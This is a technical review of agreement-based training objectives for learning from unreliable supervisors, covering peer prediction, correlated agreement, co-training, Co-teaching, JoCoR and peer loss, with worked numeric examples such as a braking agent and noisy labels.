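# Agreement Penalties for Learners Trained on Unreliable Supervision from Other Learners

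## Background: learning from a supervisor that makes mistakes

An agreement penalty is a term in a machine-learning objective that depends on how often one learner's outputs match another's. Researchers add such terms when a learner is trained by a fallible source, such as a weaker model, a partly trained agent or a second learner training at the same time. Correct labels in these cases either don't exist or cost too much to collect, so researchers use agreement as a proxy for correctness.

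Suppose a driving agent must learn when to brake using only recordings of an older agent's choices. The older agent brakes 40% of the time when braking is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong. If both situations are equally common, a new agent that never brakes will match 75% of the recorded choices, while one that brakes exactly when it should will match only 65%. Training for plain agreement therefore favours the agent that never brakes. Yet the recordings contain information about when to brake, since the older agent brakes four times as often when braking is right as when it is wrong.

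The older agent is the *supervisor*, which here means whatever supplies the training signal. Two *noise rates* describe its mistakes. The rate e+ is the probability that the supervisor reports negative when the truth is positive, and e− is the probability that it reports positive when the truth is negative. In the example, with "brake" as the positive answer, e+ = 0.6 and e− = 0.1. *Peer Loss Functions* (Liu and Guo, 2020), a paper on classifiers that learn from noisy labels, requires the two rates to add up to less than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, the supervisor is equally likely to report positive whatever the truth is, so its labels carry no information.

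A *policy* is an agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. A *training objective* is the quantity that training is meant to raise or lower. In plain imitation, the objective is the average log-probability that the learner's policy gives to the supervisor's actions, so the learner raises it by copying the supervisor's mistakes as well as its correct actions.

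Most of the theory also needs *conditional independence*, meaning that, given the true answer, one party's error is independent of the input and of the other party's error. In *Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) assume independence from the input when they analyse imitation. For a given correct action, the supervisor's chance of choosing a wrong one is the same in every state. A supervisor that forgets to brake mainly in fog violates this assumption. Fog then predicts the error, so a learner can learn to drive on in fog as if that were part of the task.

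### Two terms that go by the same name

The words "consistency" and "agreement" cover two quite different additions to an objective. A *disagreement penalty* grows when two learners' outputs differ. For learners f and g, training minimises

loss(f) + loss(g) + λ × disagreement(f, g),

where the disagreement might be the share of inputs on which the two outputs differ, and λ sets how much it matters. The penalty pulls the learners together, and it falls by the same amount whether they meet at the right answer or a wrong one.

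A *peer term* discounts agreement that carries no information. To compute it, one takes the learner's answer to one task and the supervisor's answer to a different task, drawn at random, and checks whether they match. Nothing in either task can explain such a match; it reflects only how often each party gives each answer. Training then maximises

agreement on the same task − ξ × agreement on mismatched tasks,

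where ξ is the *penalty weight*. With ξ = 1 this difference is the *correlated agreement* between the two parties.

If two learners drift towards answering "yes" to everything, the disagreement penalty drops to zero, its best possible value, while matches on mismatched tasks climb to 100%, the worst possible value for the peer term. The disagreement penalty therefore rewards uninformative agreement that the peer term penalizes. In the braking example, the peer term reverses the ranking of the two agents by subtracting the match rate on mismatched states from the match rate on the same state. The agent that never brakes matches the supervisor 75% of the time on both, so it scores 0. The correct agent matches 65% of the time on the same state and 50% on mismatched states, so it scores 0.15.

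The subtraction lowers the score for memorising a small, fixed dataset, but it does not make any other behaviour score higher than memorising. Wang and colleagues give a toy case in which the supervisor's four actions are 1, 1, 1, 0 and the learner has memorised them. Plain agreement is 1. Randomly paired actions match with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, so correlated agreement is 0.375. They describe full agreement as punished, but the exact copy still scores highest of the sixteen possible sequences of four actions. The guarantees for such objectives concern averages over all the data the supervisor could produce, where conditional independence means the errors have no pattern that a policy could learn.

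### Paying people for reports nobody can check

The peer term comes from *peer prediction*, a family of methods that score an agent's report against other agents' reports when the truth cannot be checked. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004; published in *Management Science* in 2005) introduced the method for settings such as product reviews and grant panels. According to *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), this was the first mechanism to make truth-telling a strict equilibrium without verification. A *strict equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which any participant who changes strategy alone does worse.

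They start from the idea that paying people to agree gives them a reason to hide unusual experiences. In their worked example, a product is good or bad with equal probability. A buyer of a good product has a good experience 85% of the time, and a buyer of a bad one 45% of the time. A bad experience is evidence against the product, but the next buyer still has a 54% chance of a good experience. A reviewer paid for matching the next review therefore has an incentive to report a good experience that she did not have.

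Miller and colleagues instead have the scheme's operator use each review to forecast the next reviewer's report, and pay the reviewer according to how accurate that forecast turns out to be. An honest bad review produces a forecast of 54% good and 46% bad. A false good review produces a forecast of 71% good and 29% bad, which is too optimistic given what the reviewer knows. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, which pays the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, the reviewer earns −0.69 on average for the honest review and −0.75 for the false one. She only has to trust the operator to do this arithmetic and believe that the next reviewer will be honest.

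Both conditions are demanding. The operator must know how common good products are and how often good and bad products each disappoint. And if the next reviewer is not honest, the incentive can vanish. In the same example, two reviewers who always report a good experience each score the logarithm of 0.71, about −0.34, while two honest reviewers average about −0.63. Neither dishonest reviewer gains by becoming honest if the other does not. Jurca and Faltings showed that in schemes of this sort with two possible answers, two reporters and a single task, some uninformative equilibrium always scores higher than the truth. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) starts from this result.

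### The correlated agreement score

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, designed a mechanism for paid crowd workers who could save effort by marking every image "clean". When two workers agree on a single image, their agreement doesn't show whether they looked at it. The mechanism therefore gives each worker several tasks, and *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes it as the first to do so. Workers who did not look can then be distinguished from those who did, because their answers agree as often on different images as on the same one.

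The reward for a task is 1 if the two workers agree and 0 otherwise, minus the rate at which they would agree by chance, given how often each says "yes" on other tasks. If both workers give the same fixed answer to every task, they always agree, but the amount subtracted is also 1, so their reward is zero. Workers who answer by tossing coins also average zero, even if the coins have the same bias as the truth. The calculation doesn't require knowing the workers' accuracy or the prior, which makes it much more practical than the scheme of Miller and colleagues.

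Shnayder and colleagues extended the idea to questions with more than two answers and gave it the name correlated agreement. Behind their version is a matrix, Δ, with one entry for each pair of answers i and j:

Δ(i, j) = P(i and j on the same task) − P(i) × P(j).

Entry (i, j) of Δ is the probability that one reporter sees i and the other sees j, minus what that probability would be if their observations were independent. A positive entry means that the two answers occur together more often than by chance. The scheme counts such a pair as a match and every other pair as a mismatch. It adds 1 to the score for a match on a shared task and subtracts 1 for a match between answers to two different tasks, so it can run with as few as two reporters and three tasks. Truthful reporters have an expected score equal to the sum of the positive entries, and no strategy gives a higher expected score.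 A reporter who ignores the task has an expected score of zero, because each row and column of Δ sums to zero.

When answers have an order, it matters that near-misses count as matches. If one grader gives an essay 2 out of 5, the other is more likely to give it a 3. Under a rule that rewards only identical grades, graders could gain by agreeing to merge neighbouring grades. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments of 104 questions in online courses. The condition that makes the identical-grades rule safe held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of the questions with more than three.

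Suppose each task has two possible answers, "yes" is correct on half the tasks, and two reporters are each right 80% of the time, independently. On a shared task they match when both are right (0.64) or both are wrong (0.04), for a total probability of 0.68. On mismatched tasks they match with probability 0.50, because each says "yes" half the time. Their correlated agreement is the difference, 0.18. In the matrix, both say "yes" with probability 0.34, compared with 0.25 by chance, so that entry is 0.09. The entry for two "no" answers is also 0.09, and the two mixed entries are −0.09. Two reporters who always say "yes" match on every shared task and every mismatched one, so they score 0. Plain agreement would give them 1.00 and the first pair 0.68.

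For any two conditionally independent reporters the score equals

2 × (1 − e+ − e−) × (1 − e′+ − e′−) × p(1 − p),

where the primed rates belong to the second reporter and p is the share of tasks on which "yes" is true. Dasgupta and Ghosh print their simplified version without the factor of 2, though the unsimplified expression earlier in their derivation gives 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. Noise shrinks the score without changing its sign, as long as each reporter's two rates sum to less than 1. A lopsided truth shrinks it too. If "yes" is correct on 95% of tasks, the careful pair still match 68% of the time but score only 0.034. Little is then left to separate them from reporters who ignore the task, and a finite sample can easily blur the difference.

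### What the score cannot detect

Truth-telling is one of several equilibria of this score. A reporter whose partner answers by tossing a coin scores zero on average whatever she does, so everyone tossing coins is also an equilibrium. For a learner, this means a flat objective, which does not push it toward accuracy. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that the truthful equilibrium scores at least as high as any other, provided that reporters cannot tell tasks apart before doing them. Their proof does not show which equilibrium a group will reach. Shnayder and colleagues cite related work that modelled participants who gradually move to higher-scoring strategies, and truth-telling was significantly more stable under schemes in which it scored higher than the alternatives. In some experiments with people, the participants reported honestly, but in another they colluded on uninformative answers.

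A different problem arises when all reporters relabel their answers in the same way. If both reporters look carefully and then swap "yes" and "no", they still agree on the same items and earn the same 0.18, though each is now right only 20% of the time. Dasgupta and Ghosh call this strategy unnatural and risky, and Shnayder and colleagues doubt that people would coordinate on it for no extra pay. Those judgements are about people, who already know what "yes" means. For two learners that start from random weights, the word has no set meaning unless some other part of the training signal connects it to what it describes.

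*Constant collapse* is a failure in which learners agree by giving the same answer to every question. *Wrong consensus* is a failure in which they agree on a false answer that is specific to the question. The table gives the score for several pairs of reporters when "yes" is true on half the tasks.

| What both reporters do | Match, same task | Match, mismatched tasks | Correlated agreement | Accuracy of each |
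|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge independently, 80% right | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 80% |
| Always say "yes" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 50% |
| Judge independently, then swap the labels | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 20% |
| Judge with 80% accuracy, making the same mistakes | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 80% |
| Report a shared cue unrelated to the truth | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |

Constant collapse, where every reporter gives the same answer on every task, scores zero. Wrong consensus can score higher than careful independent judgement, and as high as perfect accuracy. In the last row, the cue might be whether an essay runs past two pages, if half of the essays do. The reporters' answers then vary with the task and match because of the task, and the score can measure only these two properties.

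Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved an impossibility result from this weakness. They suppose that each participant can observe either an item's quality, which takes effort, or an irrelevant feature of it, which takes none. A mechanism that uses only reports, without advance knowledge of how the useful observations are distributed, cannot distinguish the two kinds of report, so it cannot guarantee that honest reports of quality earn everyone the highest reward. In their model, everyone observes the same value of the irrelevant feature, and that value carries no information about quality. This is an extreme case, although they say the results extend to milder ones. Shnayder and colleagues accept the problem but state that reporters have no reason to switch if the sum of positive entries in Δ is larger for the intended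 observation than for any alternative cue. In the table, this sum is 0.18 for the intended judgement and 0.50 for the cue, so the condition fails.

Dasgupta and Ghosh show that if each worker has any nonzero chance of being paired with a trusted and reasonably accurate evaluator, the equilibria in which nobody makes an effort disappear. Gao and colleagues propose replacing the peer comparison with a scheme that pays workers for agreeing with a trusted evaluator on a random sample of items and a flat amount on the rest. They prove that this simpler scheme gives a stronger guarantee of honesty, with fewer trusted checks, than any applicable peer-prediction mechanism they know of.

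### From reporters to learners

Liu and Guo apply the score to machine learning by treating a classifier's predictions as one agent's reports and the noisy labels as another's, then building a loss function on the comparison. Wang and colleagues do the same with a policy and an unreliable reward or demonstration. More recently, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) used peer prediction to evaluate and train language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. All three replace payment with a training objective, and a person's choice of strategy with gradual adjustment of a model's parameters.

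A supervisor with fixed labels removes part of the equilibrium problem, because only the learner can change its labels. If the supervisor is right 80% of the time, a learner of equal accuracy that swaps its labels matches the supervisor on 32% of shared tasks and scores −0.18, so swapping no longer helps. Two learners that train on each other's outputs have no such fixed reference. In both arrangements, a learner still benefits from learning a cue that the supervisor follows by mistake, because anything that helps predict the supervisor, including its systematic errors, raises the score.

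## Two classifiers penalised for disagreeing

Blum and Mitchell (1998) introduced co-training in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, where they used it to recognise the home pages of university courses. Labelling pages by hand took much more work than collecting unlabelled ones with a crawler. They trained one classifier on the words on each page and another on the words in links to it from other pages, and had each classifier label pages for the other. Each of these two descriptions of a page is called a *view*.

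Training started from 12 labelled pages, 3 of them course pages. In each round, each classifier picked four pages from a pool of 75 unlabelled ones: the one it rated most likely to be a course page and the three it rated least likely. Those pages joined the training set with the classifiers' labels, and both classifiers trained again. After 30 rounds, the combined classifiers had an error of 5.0%, compared with 11.1% for training on the 12 labelled pages alone and 22% for always answering "no". The error of the classifier that read the pages fell from 12.9% to 6.2%, while the link classifier's fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%. The experiment used one dataset with five random splits, and Blum and Mitchell call the results preliminary. Researchers have since applied the exchange to policies, as in CoPiEr, where two agents swap demonstrations instead of labels.

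The theory behind co-training assumes that each view is *sufficient*, meaning that some rule using that view alone always gives the right label. It also assumes that the views are conditionally independent given the label, so once we know whether a page is a course page, the words on it don't help us predict the words in its links. Two classifiers that each use one view then make conditionally independent errors.

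Under these assumptions, even a poor rule can be used to train another classifier. Suppose that 22% of pages are course pages, that "handouts" appears on 10% of pages, and that 60% of the pages with that word are course pages. A rule that accepts every page containing the word misses 73% of course pages (e+ = 0.73) and wrongly accepts 5% of the others (e− = 0.05). These rates sum to 0.78, below the limit of 1 that Liu and Guo also require. Because the views are conditionally independent, the rule's mistakes act like random noise for a classifier that uses only the links. Blum and Mitchell prove that if the link classifier's task is learnable under random label noise, the classifier can reach any desired accuracy from unlabelled pages and a weak rule like this one.

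They consider the independence assumption fairly plausible for web pages, since one person writes the page and another writes the link. They then remark that the theorem can be read as a reason to doubt that assumption, presumably because such a strong result follows from so little.

### From disagreement to error

Two classifiers choosing between two answers disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If each errs on 10% of cases, independently of the other, they disagree on 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases. Measuring the disagreement rate requires no correct labels, and under the right conditions the rate limits how often either classifier can be wrong.

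Suppose the two classifiers' errors are independent given the true class, and let their error rates within one class be a and b. They disagree at a rate of a(1 − b) + b(1 − a), which equals a + b(1 − 2a). This is at least a if a is at most one half and, by symmetry, at least b if b is at most one half. So if both classifiers do at least as well as a coin toss on each class, neither can be wrong more often than they disagree.

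In *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* (2001), Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester proved a version for finite samples and any number of classes. Their argument relies on the two views being related only through the label, so one classifier's answers can carry information about the other's only through the label. Among the cases where the second classifier gives a particular answer, d is the share where the first gives a different one. If d is below one half for every answer, the first classifier's error on the matching class is at most d/(1 − 2d), plus an allowance for sampling error. The allowance grows with the complexity of the classifiers and shrinks as the number of unlabelled examples increases.

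With d = 18%, the limit is 28%, well above the true 10%. With d = 2%, the limit is 2.1%, so the guarantee is most useful when the classifiers already agree closely. The guarantee also applies to classifiers that sometimes decline to answer, but then it covers only the answers they give.

The theorem shows that each answer corresponds to one true class, but unlabelled data is not enough to determine which. Two independent classifiers that are each wrong 90% of the time also disagree on 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of cases, because they are the first pair with "yes" and "no" swapped. Checking one classifier on three labelled cases and going by the majority would distinguish the two pairs correctly 97% of the time.

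Two classifiers also have zero disagreement if both collapse to the same constant answer, such as always outputting "yes". The theorem excludes this case because its condition must hold for each answer separately, and these classifiers never output "no". A training penalty on disagreement does not impose that condition.

Two classifiers that are wrong on the same 10% of cases also disagree on 0% of cases, but the theorem doesn't apply because their errors aren't independent. If they share half their errors, they disagree on 10% of cases instead of 18%, though neither is more accurate. A learner can therefore lower the penalty either by correcting its own mistakes or by copying its partner's. Dasgupta and colleagues say that the independence assumption is at best approximately true in practice.

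*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about a related practice, choosing among trained models by how rarely each disagrees with the group's consensus. Each private error raises a model's disagreement rate, and each error it shares with the consensus lowers the rate by the same amount. Suppose the consensus is wrong on 20% of two-answer cases. A model that makes exactly those errors never disagrees with the consensus, while a perfect model disagrees 20% of the time and so ranks lower.

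Training every model on labels with the same noise rates can produce such a consensus. If two learners each found the best match to the older driving agent's recordings, neither would ever brake, and they would agree completely. Testing them on more recordings from the same agent would not expose the problem either.

### Putting disagreement in the objective

Co-training uses agreement indirectly, through the labels the classifiers pass to each other. *Co-regularisation* adds a disagreement penalty, with weight λ, to the losses of the two learners f and g. It measures disagreement as the average of (f(x₁) − g(x₂))², where x₁ and x₂ are the two views of an example. The losses need labels, but the disagreement can also be averaged over unlabelled examples. A full version also penalises the complexity of each function.

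At λ = 0 the learners are separate, and unlabelled examples have no effect. As λ grows, the penalty rules out more of the pairs that disagree on those examples. In the limit, only pairs that never disagree remain. If the views are conditionally independent, f's output can then depend only on the true label. If f's output varied among course pages, g could not match it, because the links would not indicate which course page they pointed to. The learners then need only two numbers, one for course pages and one for the rest, and a few labelled examples can set them.

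For yes-or-no outputs, Blum and Mitchell note that only four pairs of classifiers never disagree: the correct pair, its reversal, always "yes" and always "no". The losses on labelled data must rule out the last three. If the views share some other cue, such as the name of the university, classifiers based on that cue also agree, and no amount of unlabelled data can eliminate them.

A one-example calculation shows the effect of the penalty. Suppose f's own data favour an output of 1 and g's an output of 0, so that the objective is (f − 1)² + g² + λ(f − g)². At the minimum, the outputs differ by 1/(1 + 2λ). They are 2/3 and 1/3 when λ = 1, and about 0.52 and 0.48 when λ = 10. Both approach 0.5 as λ grows, whether the truth is 1 or 0. If f's loss counted three times as much as g's, they would approach 0.75 instead. The penalty thus only brings the outputs closer together, and the value they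 approach depends on the strength of each learner's own evidence.

Under gradient descent with small steps, the penalty makes the gap between the two outputs approach its final value 1 + 2λ times as fast, but does not change the speed at which their average moves. A large weight therefore makes the learners agree long before they have finished learning. It also requires smaller steps, because otherwise the gap overshoots and oscillates. This objective has a single minimum, as do co-regularised objectives with squared losses and functions linear in their parameters, so the learners reach the same solution from any starting point. This is not guaranteed for neural networks.

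### Two networks and many wrong labels

Co-regularisation was designed for data with too few labels, but researchers have also trained pairs of networks on data with plenty of labels, many of them wrong. Both networks train on the same images and labels, without separate views, and differ only in their random starting weights.

*Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) relies on the fact that deep networks learn the regular patterns in their data before they memorise wrong labels. Early in training, the examples with a small loss are therefore mostly correctly labelled. Each of two networks selects the small-loss examples from every batch for the other to train on. Over the first ten epochs, or passes through the data, the share kept falls from everything to one minus the noise rate, which the method assumes is known. A network that trained on its own selection would keep reinforcing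 its mistakes, but a partner with different weights may filter out some of them.

Co-teaching was tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with corrupted training labels. When 45% of the labels in each class were changed to one particular other class, it reached 87.63% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 56.52% for ordinary training. With 20% of labels changed at random, it reached 97.25%, but a method that estimated the noise rates and corrected for them reached 98.80%.

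Co-teaching depends on its two networks being different, but Yu, Han and colleagues (2019) found in *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?* that the distance between the networks' output probabilities shrank steadily during training. Once both networks select the same examples, exchanging them has no effect, and each network is effectively training on its own choices. Their method, Co-teaching+, first discards every example on which the networks make the same prediction. Each network then selects small-loss examples from the remainder for its partner. In their measurements, this kept the networks different.

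On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of photographs, Co-teaching+ scored 41.19% with half the labels randomly changed, compared with 37.09% for Co-teaching. It scored slightly lower than Co-teaching, 26.54% to 27.41%, when 45% of the labels were changed to one similar class. The Tiny-ImageNet runs used ordinary Co-teaching for their first 100 epochs, so the result isn't evidence for using disagreement alone from the start.

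A year later, Wei, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Combating Noisy Labels by Agreement*, asked whether disagreement was necessary at all. Their method, JoCoR, does the opposite and trains both networks on

(1 − λ) × supervised loss + λ × divergence between the two networks' predictions.

The divergence measures how far apart the two sets of output probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. JoCoR trains both networks on the combined loss and also uses it to select examples, so it treats an example as probably clean if both networks fit its label and agree with each other.

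Wei and colleagues ran all the methods themselves, and their test accuracies, in per cent, include these:

| Data and label noise | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | Co-teaching+ | JoCoR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% random | 69.18 | 78.23 | 78.71 | 85.73 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% random | 42.71 | 71.30 | 57.05 | 79.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 80% random | 16.24 | 26.58 | 24.19 | 27.78 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% random | 16.97 | 34.96 | 40.04 | 43.49 |
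| CIFAR-100, 40% between similar classes | 27.29 | 28.35 | 33.62 | 32.70 |
| Clothing1M, real errors | 64.68 | 68.51 | 58.79 | 69.79 |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes, and Clothing1M contains a million clothing images with labels that were already noisy. JoCoR comes first in every row but one. Wei and colleagues attribute the poor results of Co-teaching+ under heavy noise to its two filters, which leave very few examples to train on, many of them mislabelled. In the 2019 paper, though, Co-teaching+ beat Co-teaching on CIFAR-10 with half the labels changed. That paper used a smaller network for CIFAR-10, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other, and each team found its own method best overall.

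With λ set to 0, which removes the penalty, and half the labels randomly changed, accuracy peaked and then fell as the networks memorised wrong labels. With the penalty, accuracy on MNIST hardly fell, and the largest of the four weights tested there, 0.95, worked best. The penalty probably helped because random label errors have no pattern, so each network memorises them in its own way and at its own pace, and penalising disagreement suppresses these private errors. At a penalty weight of 0.95, the labels still had a weight of 0.05, which was enough to keep the networks from giving every image the same answer.

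### Human errors and the case for difference

Artificial noise of this kind suits a disagreement penalty because whether a label is wrong depends only on the class and not on the image, whereas people make mistakes on particular images. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports results on CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 that people relabelled. On the cleanest set of labels, with 9% errors, JoCoR scores 90.6%, Co-teaching 89.9% and ordinary training 88.8%. On the worst set, with 40.2% errors, ordinary training scores highest at 67.7%, followed by JoCoR at 66.7% and Co-teaching at 62.3%. On CIFAR-100N, also with 40.2% errors, JoCoR and Co-teaching both score about 7 points below ordinary training.

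Fan and Li took some of the results for older methods from earlier publications, and their figure for JoCoR on CIFAR-10 with 50% random noise is 53.3%, far below the 79.41% in the original paper. Despite this discrepancy, the comparison with ordinary training on human labels counts against both methods. If people tend to mistake the same cats for dogs, both networks can learn that mistake from the images, and neither exchanging examples nor penalising disagreement will remove it.

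The paper that introduces TRACE gives more direct evidence of shared error. Many newer methods replace suspicious labels with the model's own predictions, which in one common design are the average of two networks' predictions. On the CIFAR-100N examples whose labels looked cleanest, these predictions matched the given label 99.7% of the time but were correct only 74.7% of the time. TRACE therefore judges the given label and the proposed replacement separately. Disagreement between two networks still lowers the trust placed in a label, but it plays a minor role. Adding TRACE to an existing method brought accuracy on the worst CIFAR-10N labels to 93.5%, so JoCoR and Co-teaching now serve mainly as baselines.

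Other work tries to preserve the differences between models while letting them learn from each other. *Corroborative Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two language models that identify relations between entities in text. Their overall scores differed by only 0.2 points, yet one model alone was right on 636 examples and the other alone on 618. Always choosing the right model for each example would score 7.3 points higher than the better model. In the paper's comparison, training for agreement corrected many errors but also overwrote many correct answers.

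While training both models on the labels, Zhang and colleagues test whether each model's internal representations can predict changes in the other's scores on groups of examples held out from the fit. Changes that can't be predicted this way incur a larger penalty. The method doesn't match outputs, so the models may still give different answers. On all six language tasks, it did better than training the models separately with the same added capacity. The experiments used ordinary task labels, so they don't show how well the method works with an unreliable supervisor.

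When the models' answers are the only signal, recent papers advise first making sure that the models differ. *Constructing Structured Decision Sources for Consensus-Based Pseudo-Label Learning* (2026) treats diversity as something to build and verify before any vote, since adding more voters doesn't help if they all make the same mistakes. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) found that combining language models from different families (Llama, Mistral and Qwen) made their consensus more informative. Models with similar training data may agree on popular misconceptions.

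Disagreement can also help during training. In *Learning from Consensus and Disagreement* (2026), a language model trained only towards its own most common answers at first improved on a mathematics test, then declined more than any other version. Adding a term that used the minority answers made the decline more gradual. Using an answer key to remove wrong majority answers kept training steadier still, but this was only a diagnostic, because a learner without correct labels has no answer key.

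## Peer loss: a classifier trained on noisy labels

Peer loss needs only one learner, because the noisy labels take the place of the second. Liu and Guo treat these labels as one agent's reports. They imagine a second agent who sees the answers of the best possible classifier and can pass them on or change them. Every other classifier then corresponds to a way of misreporting those answers, so a score that makes honest reporting optimal also makes the best classifier optimal. They use correlated agreement as the score and reverse its sign so that training can minimise it.

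For each training example, with input x and noisy label ỹ, the method draws two other examples at random. It takes the input x₁ from one and the label ỹ₂ from the other. The peer loss is

ℓ(f(x), ỹ) − ξ × ℓ(f(x₁), ỹ₂),

where f is the classifier, ℓ is an ordinary classification loss and ξ is the penalty weight, which Liu and Guo call α and first set to 1. The simplest choice of ℓ is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

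The noise rates don't appear in the peer loss formula. An earlier correction by Natarajan and colleagues also removes the effect of label noise on average, but the user has to supply both rates.

### How the noise cancels

Liu and Guo state in Lemma 2 that, when ξ = 1, the expected peer loss on noisy labels is (1 − e+ − e−) times its value on true labels. If that factor is positive, the same classifier minimises both losses.

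To see why, let L₊ be the loss that f would have on an input if its label were positive, and L₋ the loss if it were negative. The supervisor labels a truly positive input correctly with probability 1 − e+, so the expected loss there is

(1 − e+)L₊ + e+L₋ = (1 − e+ − e−)L₊ + (e−L₊ + e+L₋).

On a truly negative input it is

(1 − e−)L₋ + e−L₊ = (1 − e+ − e−)L₋ + (e−L₊ + e+L₋).

For either true class, the expected noisy loss is a fixed fraction of the true loss plus the remainder e−L₊ + e+L₋. Averaged over all inputs, the noisy loss is therefore (1 − e+ − e−) times the true loss, plus the average remainder.

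In a mismatched pair, the label has nothing to do with the input. If p is the share of inputs that are truly positive, the label is positive with probability

p(1 − e+) + (1 − p)e− = (1 − e+ − e−)p + e−

and negative with probability (1 − e+ − e−)(1 − p) + e+. The expected loss on a mismatched pair is the average over inputs of

(1 − e+ − e−)[pL₊ + (1 − p)L₋] + (e−L₊ + e+L₋).

The term in square brackets is the loss against a true label taken from another example. The remainder is the same as before, so it cancels in the subtraction. This leaves (1 − e+ − e−) times the difference between the true loss and the loss on mismatched true labels, which is the peer loss on clean data.

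The derivation uses the same e+ for every positive input and the same e− for every negative one, so it fails if the noise depends on the input. The two noise rates must also sum to less than 1. At 1, the factor is zero and every classifier has the same expected loss. Above 1, the factor is negative, and minimizing the loss favors the classifier that does worst on the true labels.

Learning requires more examples when the factor 1 − e+ − e− is positive but small. Liu and Guo's bound on the excess error is proportional to 1/(1 − e+ − e−) and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. With balanced classes and a factor of 0.3, the same guarantee requires about eleven times as many examples as it would with clean labels.

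### An example where the peer term changes the answer

The driving agent's noise rates, e+ = 0.6 and e− = 0.1, give a factor of 0.3. The supervisor gives a positive label to 40% of truly positive inputs and 10% of truly negative ones. Half the inputs are truly positive, so 25% of all labels are positive. The table gives the expected 0–1 loss for each possible answer.

| True class | Classifier's answer | Loss on the input's own label | Loss on a mismatched label | Peer loss |
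|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Yes | 0.60 | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| Positive | No | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Negative | Yes | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Negative | No | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.15 |

Plain training minimises the loss on each input's own label, so the classifier predicts "no" for both classes. The peer loss is lowest when the classifier predicts "yes" for positive inputs and "no" for negative ones.

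The peer term in effect moves the threshold at which the classifier answers "yes". With plain training, the classifier answers "yes" if the supervisor labels an input positive more than 50% of the time. With ξ = 1, it answers "yes" if the supervisor labels that input positive more often than inputs in general, which here means more than 25% of the time. The general formula for the threshold is (1 − ξ) × 50% + ξ × 25%. Any weight between 0.4 and 1.6 puts the threshold between the two classes' rates of 10% and 40%, so the weight doesn't have to be exact in this example.

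### Unequal classes and the penalty weight

The weight ξ matters more when some inputs are ambiguous and the classes are unequal. With ξ = 1, the classifier answers "yes" whenever an input is more likely than average to be positive. If 10% of inputs are positive, it answers "yes" for an input with an 11% chance of being positive, although "no" would be right 89% of the time.

Lemma 3 describes the same behaviour in terms of error rates. With ξ = 1, peer loss minimises the share of positives that the classifier misses plus the share of negatives that it wrongly accepts. Suppose again that 10% of inputs are positive. One classifier misses half of the positives and accepts 1% of the negatives, so its overall error is 5.9%. Another misses 10% of the positives and accepts 20% of the negatives, so its overall error is 19%. Minimising peer loss selects the second, because its two rates sum to 0.30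 instead of 0.51. The second classifier may suit a screening test for a rare disease, but it isn't the most accurate. Liu and Guo bound the extra error by |2p − 1|, but this is 80 percentage points here, which guarantees very little.

Theorem 4 gives the weight that makes peer loss minimise overall error again:

ξ* = 1 − (1 − e+ − e−) × (2p − 1)/(2q − 1),

where q is the share of noisy labels that are positive. With balanced classes, ξ* is 1. With equal noise rates it is 0, because plain 0–1 loss is already unaffected by such noise. With the driving agent's noise rates, ξ* is about 0.68 if 10% of inputs are positive and 1.14 if 60% are. The weight rises above 1 when the noise changes which class looks more common.

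Only q in this formula can be read from the data, so a user who doesn't know the noise rates can't calculate ξ*. This weakens the method's main selling point. Liu and Guo suggest tuning the weight on held-out data, but in their experiments the held-out labels are noisy too. Choosing the weight by plain accuracy on such labels brings back the bias that peer loss is meant to remove. Resampling the data until the true classes are balanced avoids the problem, but requires knowing the true labels or something close to them.

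These results concern the 0–1 loss, which has no useful gradient, so in practice a smooth loss replaces it. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the label. Liu and Guo prove that a smooth version still leads to low 0–1 error under either of two sets of conditions. The first requires that the classes are balanced, that ξ = 1, and that the best classifier on clean data is also the worst on reversed labels. The second requires both noise rates to be below one half and a particular relation between the weight, the noise rates and the class balance. The second set also makes the expected loss convex in the classifier's outputs, so as a function of those outputs it has no false minima. With cross-entropy the subtracted term has no upper limit, which can make training unstable.

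### The determinant loss

A year before peer loss, Xu, Cao and colleagues (2019) derived another noise-resistant loss, *L_DMI*, from peer prediction. They start with the example of a careless annotator of medical images, 10% of which show malignant growths. The annotator labels every benign image correctly but labels 90% of the malignant ones "benign". A classifier that always answers "benign" matches 99% of these labels, while a perfect classifier matches 91%.

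Their measure, *determinant-based mutual information* (DMI), uses a matrix U with one row for each answer of the classifier and one column for each label. Each entry is the probability of that answer and label occurring together. The loss is −log|det U|. It survives label noise because, if T is the matrix of noise probabilities,

U(noisy) = U(clean) × T, so |det U(noisy)| = |det U(clean)| × |det T|.

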